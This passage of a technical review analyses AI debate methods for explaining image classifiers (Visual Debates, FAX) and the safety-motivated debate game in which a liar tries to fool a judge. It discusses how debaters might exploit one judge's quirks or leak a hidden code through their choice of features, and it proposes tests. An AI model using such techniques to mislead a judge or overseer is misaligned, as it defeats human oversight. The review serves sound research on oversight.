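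| AFHQ | 256 | 61% | 78% | 78% | 82% |

Each player names one feature per step, so 20 steps allow up to 40 choices from a codebook of 64. The 94% result on digits is therefore weak evidence that the players can pick out the few features that matter. When each player has only four steps, they get barely half of the digits right.

Committing to a class seems to matter less here than in the pixel game. Kori, Glocker and Toni argue that it should make no difference when the players are optimal, because players in their game work out their claims from the features they exchange. Without commitment, debates on digits reach 58%, 61% and 75% at four, six and ten steps, close to the figures for the codebook of 128.

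### Do the players divide the features?

The evidence for the second hypothesis is the split ratio:

split ratio = features that only the first player uses / all features used

Most of the reported ratios lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Kori, Glocker and Toni take this to mean that the players differ 40% to 60% of the time, as the hypothesis predicts.

Random choices would give much the same result. If each player named ten distinct features at random from a codebook of 64, they would have 1.6 in common on average, and about 46% of all the features named would come only from the first player. If they named equally many features with no overlap, that figure would be 50%. The comparison is rough because the published ratio pools features over the whole training set. The training objective also rewards the players for choosing different features, so some separation would appear whether or not the hypothesis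 were true.

The split ratio can't show whether the first player's features occur in fewer classes. A better test would be to count the classes each feature occurs in.

Kori, Glocker and Toni also hypothesize that hiding one of the supporter's features should change the network's confidence but not its answer, while hiding one of the opponent's should change the answer too. This is a problem because an ordinary occlusion test would then identify the opponent's features as decisive, even though they are supposed to be the ones that several classes share.

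The method displays a feature by stretching a coarse map of its activity over the image. The maps of two features can cover the same area, even though the features are separate in the codebook. Kori, Glocker and Toni acknowledge that the maps can overlap and that the meaning of the displayed regions is somewhat subjective.

### Free Argumentative Exchanges

The later method, which Kori, Rago and Toni call FAX, gives each class its own codebook and agent. For a given image, the agent for the network's top class is the proponent, and the agent for the runner-up is the opponent. They argue over whether the image belongs to the top class.

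Each agent has a private classifier, which takes a set of features and returns a confidence in the claim between 0 and 1. A threshold separates accepting the claim from rejecting it. The proponent starts with features from its own codebook that support the claim, and the opponent starts with features from its own codebook that attack it. They take turns contributing one feature at a time, and the proponent goes first.

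When an agent receives a feature z from the other side, it works out what the feature does to its own confidence:

effect of z = confidence given the features so far and z − confidence given the features so far

Each agent treats a feature as an attack if it sees the feature's effect as negative, and as a support otherwise. The two agents may therefore classify the same feature differently, which is why the exchange is called "free". In an example about choosing a pizzeria, one agent gives pineapple as a reason to stay away, and the other, who likes pineapple, counts it as a reason to go.

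Suppose the claim is "cat", the threshold for accepting it is 0.5, and the opponent's confidence is 0.30 (invented numbers). The proponent contributes the ears, which raises the opponent's confidence to 0.42. The opponent records the ears as support but still rejects the claim. If the whiskers later raise its confidence to 0.55, the opponent accepts the claim and the exchange ends in agreement. An exchange also ends when new features become too similar to those already named, even if the agents still disagree.

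The debate has no separate judge. During training, the proponent's reward is its own confidence in the claim, and the opponent's is the negative of its own confidence. An agent can therefore earn a high reward by naming features that keep its own classifier's output in line with its position, regardless of how they affect the other agent.

### The numbers

Kori, Rago and Toni tested FAX on AFHQ and on FFHQ, a collection of human faces, using two standard network designs. They explained normally trained networks, networks trained with 10% of the labels randomly switched, and untrained networks with random weights. Correctness is how often the surrogate predicts the true class from an image's codebook features. Completeness is how often it matches the original network's prediction using the features in the exchange. Consensus is how often the agents end in agreement, and the persuasion rate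 is how often the opponent ends at the proponent's starting position.

The results for the larger design, DenseNet-121, were:

| Images and training | Network's accuracy | Correctness | Completeness | Best baseline's completeness | Consensus | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ, normal | 96% | 78% | 99% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| AFHQ, switched labels | 47% | 71% | 91% | 47% | 44% | 41% |
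| AFHQ, untrained | 32% | 55% | 72% | 36% | 26% | 77% |
| FFHQ, normal | 92% | 96% | 96% | 74% | 42% | 33% |
| FFHQ, switched labels | 61% | 91% | 100% | 48% | 54% | 50% |
| FFHQ, untrained | 48% | 53% | 97% | 41% | 9% | 38% |

The baselines are Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, a SHAP-based method, and LIME, all of which score parts of the input. FAX has much higher completeness than all of them in every row. But its surrogate was trained to imitate the network and the baselines weren't, so the gap doesn't show that FAX finds better features.

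Correctness and completeness are also hard to reconcile. On faces with switched labels, the network is right 61% of the time and the surrogate 91%. If both figures use the same test labels, the surrogate must disagree with the network on at least 30% of images when it has all the codebook features. Yet when it has only the features from the exchange, its agreement with the network rounds to 100%. It is odd that the surrogate would match the network better with fewer features.

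One possible explanation is that the features act as a code for the class. The codebooks belong to particular classes, and the network's own ranking determines which two agents take part, so the features' origin alone narrows the answer to two classes. Kori, Rago and Toni don't report a control that removes this hint, and it's unclear how much the surrogate uses it.

Consensus is also hard to interpret. In Visual Debates, high consensus is supposed to mean that the network's features are unambiguous, while in FAX it is supposed to be a sign that features have leaked between the codebooks, since the agents learned to disagree. The higher consensus after switching labels fits the FAX interpretation. Kori, Rago and Toni also conclude that untrained networks produce less consensus and less persuasion than trained ones, but their figures support this only in part. Across the two designs and two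 collections, the untrained network has the lowest consensus in two of the four cases and the lowest persuasion in one.

On AFHQ with an untrained network, the persuasion rate is 51 percentage points higher than the consensus rate. So in at least 51% of these exchanges, the opponent ended with the proponent's original position, which the proponent no longer held. Calling this persuasion in any ordinary sense would be misleading.

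### Does the network rely on the debated features?

High completeness shows that the surrogate can reproduce the network's answer from the debated features. The network may still have reached that answer in a different way, since two classifiers can agree on every test image while relying on different features.

To test whether the classifier relies on the debated features, the experimenters would have to alter those features inside the original network and check whether its answer changes more than when they alter the same number of random features. None of the published metrics measures this. Completeness was 97% for an untrained network on human faces, although that network had learned nothing about faces. An explanation can therefore match a network's answers without pointing to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

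The clearest published criticism of Visual Debates comes from the same research group. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025), which all three inventors of Visual Debates co-wrote, states that using surrogates and codebook features limits how faithful the explanations are and how well people can interpret them. *Object-Centric Explananda via Agent Negotiation* (Teoh, 2025), a master's thesis that two of the inventors supervised, adds that the features often correspond to ambiguous parts of the image.

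Their replacement, OCEAN, has two agents cooperate to classify a picture by selecting whole objects in it. The selected objects determine the prediction, so OCEAN needs no surrogate. On one set of computer-drawn scenes, its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary network.

No user study of Visual Debates or FAX seems to exist. Teoh and colleagues surveyed people about OCEAN and several saliency methods. Participants guessed the predicted class from each explanation, then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on six statements. OCEAN averaged 4.5, LIME 4.0 and the others between 3.2 and 3.8. The scenes were artificial, and Teoh thanks friends for taking part in the project's user studies, so the ratings may be generous. They are also weak evidence about adversarial debate, because OCEAN's agents share a reward.

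### From learned features to pixels

A learned feature can respond to a large part of an image. For example, one codebook entry might respond to the whole closed loop of a 6, which would take many pixels to show. So even if the players in Visual Debates did separate unique features from shared ones, players limited to three pixels each might not be able to. The coarse maps also can't show which pixels inside a region mattered.

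FAX also trains the codebooks, the surrogate and the agents under one combined objective, whereas the judge in the 2018 game was frozen. Joint training leaves room for the agents and the surrogate to develop a code, and the ring of images that Wäldchen and colleagues constructed shows that an opponent doesn't always prevent this.

The players in Visual Debates and FAX learn general strategies from many images, whereas the 2018 players search each image from scratch. Learning this way should make it harder to find a rare combination that fools the surrogate on a particular image. No experiment has varied the players' strength in either method, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

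The images that the network misclassifies are the most informative for the pixel question. On these, the proponent defends a false class, and the opponent often defends the true one, because the true class is often the runner-up. If the opponent won more often on these images than on the rest, the debated features would reflect something beyond the network's prediction. The published averages combine both groups, and with normal training only 4% of the animal photographs are misclassified, so the averages could hide even a large difference.

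Experimenters could also run an explanatory debate with pixels. They would train a sparse judge to imitate a full-image classifier's answers and have the players argue for that classifier's top two classes. They would then redraw the strokes around the revealed pixels in the complete image and record whether the full-image classifier changed its answer. If the classifier gets nearly every digit right, its labels would almost match the true ones, so the players would probably reveal much the same pixels as in a debate about the true digit. If every 5 had a dot in the corner, the players might well reveal the dot in both kinds of debate, but that would be the right choice only in the explanatory one.

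## Whether few-pixel evidence convinces other models and people

If every 5 in a collection had a dot in the corner, a second network trained on the same images would probably respond to the dot too, while a person new to the collection would ignore it. This suggests a test for pixels that win debates, which is to show them to a different judge and then to people. The three readings of a winning pixel predict different results:

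| What the pixels are | Separately trained judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a class-defining region | Convinced | Convinced, if they can see enough of the stroke |
| Statistical clues that mean nothing to people | Convinced, if it has learned the same clues | Not convinced |
| Exploits of one judge's errors | Not convinced | Not convinced |

The nearest evidence comes from experiments without a debate, in which a program looks for the few pixels that a classifier needs.

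### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels that keeps a classifier's confidence above a threshold when all the others are hidden. Write f(x_S) for the probability that the classifier gives to a class when it sees only the pixels in S, and τ for the threshold. Then S is a sufficient input subset if

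f(x_S) ≥ τ, and f(x_R) < τ for every smaller set R contained in S

Nobody can check every subset of 784 pixels, so they use a procedure called backward selection:

1. Start with the whole image. Hide each visible pixel in turn, record the probability, and put the pixel back.
2. Permanently hide the pixel whose absence leaves the probability highest.
3. Repeat until every pixel is hidden, keeping a record of the order.
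4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the probability reaches τ.

For an MNIST digit, the first three steps take 307,720 evaluations of the classifier. The search can't stop when the probability first drops below τ, because the probability sometimes recovers as more pixels disappear. For one image of a 9, stopping early would have produced a much larger set than necessary. No single pixel can be removed from the finished set, but a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the image. The program can also hide the finished set and search the remaining pixels for another one.

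In debate terms, this is a single debater arguing for the class that the classifier already prefers, with no limit on the number of pixels. Unlike in the 2018 game, a black pixel can count as evidence where many digits have ink, because the program fills each hidden pixel with that pixel's average brightness across the dataset.

Carter and colleagues ran the procedure on MNIST with τ = 0.7 and two networks: a convolutional one that classified 99.1% of test digits correctly, and one that connected every pixel to every unit in its first layer and classified 98.3% correctly. For the digit 4, the convolutional network mostly needed continuous strokes from a small part of the digit. One common pattern was a pair of parallel slanted lines, which the paper describes as never occurring in other digits. The other network needed pixels scattered over the whole digit.

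Pixel sets that convinced one of these networks usually failed to convince the other. This complicates the test, because a person would probably accept parallel slanted lines as part of a 4. A second judge may reject good evidence because it has learned to recognise the digit by its overall shape.

### Pictures with 95% of the pixels missing

In *Overinterpretation*, Carter and colleagues applied their retraining test to pixels found in this way. They used three network designs common at the time and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each. They kept the 5% of pixels chosen by backward selection, about 51 per image, and set the rest to zero. They then trained new networks on only these reduced images.

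| Network | Whole images | Original network on selected 5% | New network trained on selected 5% | New network trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The networks lost almost no accuracy with 95% of the picture removed. When the experimenters kept 10% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a new Inception v3 network classified 71.4% of them correctly, compared with 77.2% for the original network on the full photographs.

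Four people then tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They classified 19.2% correctly from the selected 5% of pixels, 40.0% from 30% of the pixels and 68.2% from half. Random guessing would get 10% right, and people get about 94% right when they see whole images. Carter and colleagues suggest that the participants beat chance on the sparsest images because of colour, since blue sky makes an airplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

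Overinterpretation occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence in parts of an image that make no sense to people. On ImageNet, the pixels it relied on often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. These are close to pure examples of the statistical reading, since the pixels still predict the class of new images.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the networks had trained on thousands of labeled sparse pictures and the participants had seen no training images. The participants may just have needed practice. They were also shown only selected pixels, never random ones, so we can't tell whether selection made the pictures easier or harder for people to read.

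### Information in the pixels, or in the choice of pixels

The selected pixels transferred badly to other models without retraining. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy. On the same pixels, accuracy was only 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained from different starting weights, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16.

The second network failed partly because it had trained only on whole images. Such networks do no better than chance on random 5% subsets of pixels, but this one did well above chance on the selected pixels, so some of the evidence transferred. Evidence might well transfer better between two sparse judges, since both would have trained on images with only a few pixels revealed.

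Retraining removed the problem entirely, even across designs. The paper concludes that the selected pixels contain valid signals whatever design selected them. But the detailed results also suggest a leak:

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on whole images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
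| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy in each row depends much more on which network chose the pixels than on which network was trained on them. A ResNet20 gets 92.5% when trained on whole images, but 94.9% when trained on just 51 pixels per image chosen by a ResNet18. Those pixels contain no information that the whole image lacks, so the extra accuracy must come from the selection.

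The selecting network may have removed distracting pixels, or the arrangement of the selected pixels may reveal the class they were selected for, as in the code with sea and sky. The second is possible because the network processed each whole test image before selecting pixels. Selecting for the predicted class doesn't prevent this. The prediction is right about 95% of the time, so a network that could infer the predicted class from the arrangement would also score about 95%.

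The random pixels provide better evidence, because a random choice can't encode the class. New networks classified about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly from random pixels, five times the chance rate. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 classified 64.5% of photographs correctly from a random 10% of their pixels, only 6.8 points less than from the selected ones. When it could make five guesses, it did slightly better with random pixels (85.4% against 83.7%), which would make sense if the selected ones mostly indicated a single class. ResNet50, another network design, didn't show this reversal, so the explanation is uncertain.

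So scattered pixels that probably look like noise to most people still carry real class information, which makes the statistical reading of the debate pixels quite plausible. But Carter and colleagues' experiment can't establish how much of the gain from selection comes from better evidence.

Their work also shows that the positions of selected pixels can be misleading. ResNet20's selected pixels clustered along the bottom border of the images, apparently because of how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels rather than because the network depended on the ground. When the experimenters broke ties at random, the cluster moved towards the centre. A search over debate moves could easily produce similar patterns, especially where many pixels have nearly the same effect on the judge.

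### Minimal pixel sets in newer networks

Most of those networks are now about a decade old. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for minimal pixel sets in 15 networks, including vision transformers and a model with about a billion parameters. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and versions of the networks from February 2024.

Their program hides combinations of large blocks of the image and checks whether the network's answer changes. It then divides the blocks that affect the answer into smaller ones, repeats the process from different starting divisions, and ranks the pixels by their influence. Finally, it reveals pixels in that order until the network ranks its original class first again, at any level of confidence.

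The average set covered 5% to 8% of the picture for the ConvNeXt and EVA networks, 10% to 16% for the other vision transformers, 13% to 14% for the ResNets and 23% to 25% for the Inception family. Newer and larger networks still classify images from small fragments, in several cases smaller than those older networks need. Kelly and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting, although the networks with the smallest sets were also among the most accurate.

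The sets also differed in position. For one photograph of a seashell, most of the networks needed pixels from the upper part of the shell, but a ResNet needed a different region that shared no pixels with the set it was compared with. Debates judged by those networks could reveal different parts of the shell, and each part could be genuine evidence.

The search method also affects which pixels end up in a set. For Inception v3, Kelly and colleagues' sets cover 24% of the picture on average. Carter and colleagues needed only 9% for the same design, even though they required at least 90% confidence. The two studies used different photographs, and Carter and colleagues used only those that the network already classified confidently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two programs find different kinds of sets. Kelly and colleagues' program works with blocks, while Carter and colleagues'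 removes scattered pixels. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which the block method's sets almost always lay inside or overlapped the area that people had marked as the object. Debates with single pixels and with cells could differ in the same way, and those with cells would probably look more sensible to people.

The studies also disagree about misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, but in the newer study misclassified photographs had larger sets for all 15 networks. Players in a debate have so few pixels that the liar would have an advantage if false answers generally needed less evidence than true ones. Neither result settles whether lying takes fewer pixels, because both studies measured sets for the answer that the network gave by itself, whereas a liar has to argue for a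 class that the judge may not favour at all.

### One pixel to check a claim

People have judged an image debate in a very different game. In 2018, Irving and colleagues released a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to persuade a third, who can't see it, which animal it shows. One argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. They can talk freely, draw rectangles to show where things are, and lie. Each may also reveal one pixel, which is guaranteed to be genuine.

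In one example, the honest player points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that, so he says the animal is a dog in the grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that a blade would continue above or below the rectangle. The argument goes on until they disagree about a particular pixel and the liar has no good excuse left. The honest player then reveals that pixel.

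Irving and colleagues report that the honest player tended to win their informal games at OpenAI, but they give no counts. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask questions, because inventing a detailed and consistent lie takes time. This limit makes the game fairer, but it also means some of the honest player's advantage came from not having to invent anything.

One person who played several games and won many of them found the single pixel less useful than expected. A cat's whiskers are good evidence, but a single light pixel cannot show that they exist because it could just as easily be pale fur or a reflection. On a black cat, a dark pixel could belong to the nose or the chest. The players conveyed most of their information by marking the eyes, ears and nose with rectangles.

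The pixel worked reliably only for the shape of the pupil. If the player arguing for a cat draws a tall, narrow box around it and the player arguing for a dog draws a square one, they must disagree about the pixels on either side of the narrow box. Revealing one of them shows who is right. As in Kovařík and Carey's example of the dog's ear, the pixel is decisive only because of what the players have already claimed:

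value of a pixel in the silent game = log [P(pixel | cat) / P(pixel | dog)]

value of a pixel in the spoken game = log [P(pixel | one player's claim) / P(pixel | the other player's claim)]

The second value can be very large when the first is close to zero. So even a careful count of honest wins in the cat-and-dog game would show only that people can use a pixel to catch a false statement, not that they find debate-chosen pixels convincing.

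Interpreting the pixels can still be a problem. In one game, a player claimed that a dark grey pixel, with a brightness of about 64 out of 255, was part of the pupil. The opponent then revealed a neighbouring pixel with a brightness of about 8, which was actually in the pupil. The first player had told the truth about the colour but lied about what it belonged to. A judge needs some idea of how dark a pupil should be to interpret either pixel.

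Later work has mostly moved further towards verbal arguments. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two AI models argue about an image before a judge that can't see it. They are told to support their answers with observations such as position, colour and size. The judge evaluates them solely on those arguments, so the evidence that persuades it is a description of the image rather than part of the image.

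Replacing people with AI judges may also change the outcome. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied debates over pairs of opposing written statements and, according to its title, found such a difference. It is unknown whether the same gap exists for pixels, but showing that the pixels convince a second network would be a poor substitute for asking people.

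### Showing debate pixels to a second judge

No published experiment seems to have taken the pixels chosen in a debate before one judge and shown them to a separately trained judge or to people. The AI Safety Camp replication rebuilt the whole game and compared win rates. This shows that players can win before another judge, but not that the same pixels would convince both judges.

The 36-cell game in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* would let experimenters run the first part of this test with few resources. They can work out the winning masks from the paper's released files. They would then train several more judges on random masks, changing only the starting weights, and record each judge's output on the winning masks.

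Even masks with good evidence will usually score lower with the new judges, because the search favours masks that the first judge happens to overrate, so the useful comparison is between true and false claims. On ordinary digits, the lone advocate defends a false class on 960 of the 10,000 test images. If the new judges mostly reject those 960 claims but accept the true ones, the false claims probably depended on quirks of the first judge. If the new judges accept the false claims too, the cells mislead judges trained on random masks in general, for example by showing the bottom curve that a 5 and a 6 share. The experimenters would also need to check random masks of the same 960 digits, since some of those digits may just be badly written.

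People can hardly name a digit from six dots, so a better test would be to give them the two digits in dispute and ask which one the image shows. Guessing would then be right half the time. Separate groups could see the honest player's pixels, the liar's pixels, all six together, or random inked pixels from the same digits. With 400 independent answers per group, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Participants should also get practice with feedback, which Carter and colleagues' participants didn't have.

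Asking people for their confidence after each pixel would show which pixels changed their minds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* already records its judges' confidence on a 0 to 100 scale before the debate begins. If people became more accurate after the honest player's pixels but not after random ones, the pixels would show something that people can recognise. If only the other judges improved, the statistical reading would be more likely, provided the judges could not learn a code from the players' choices.
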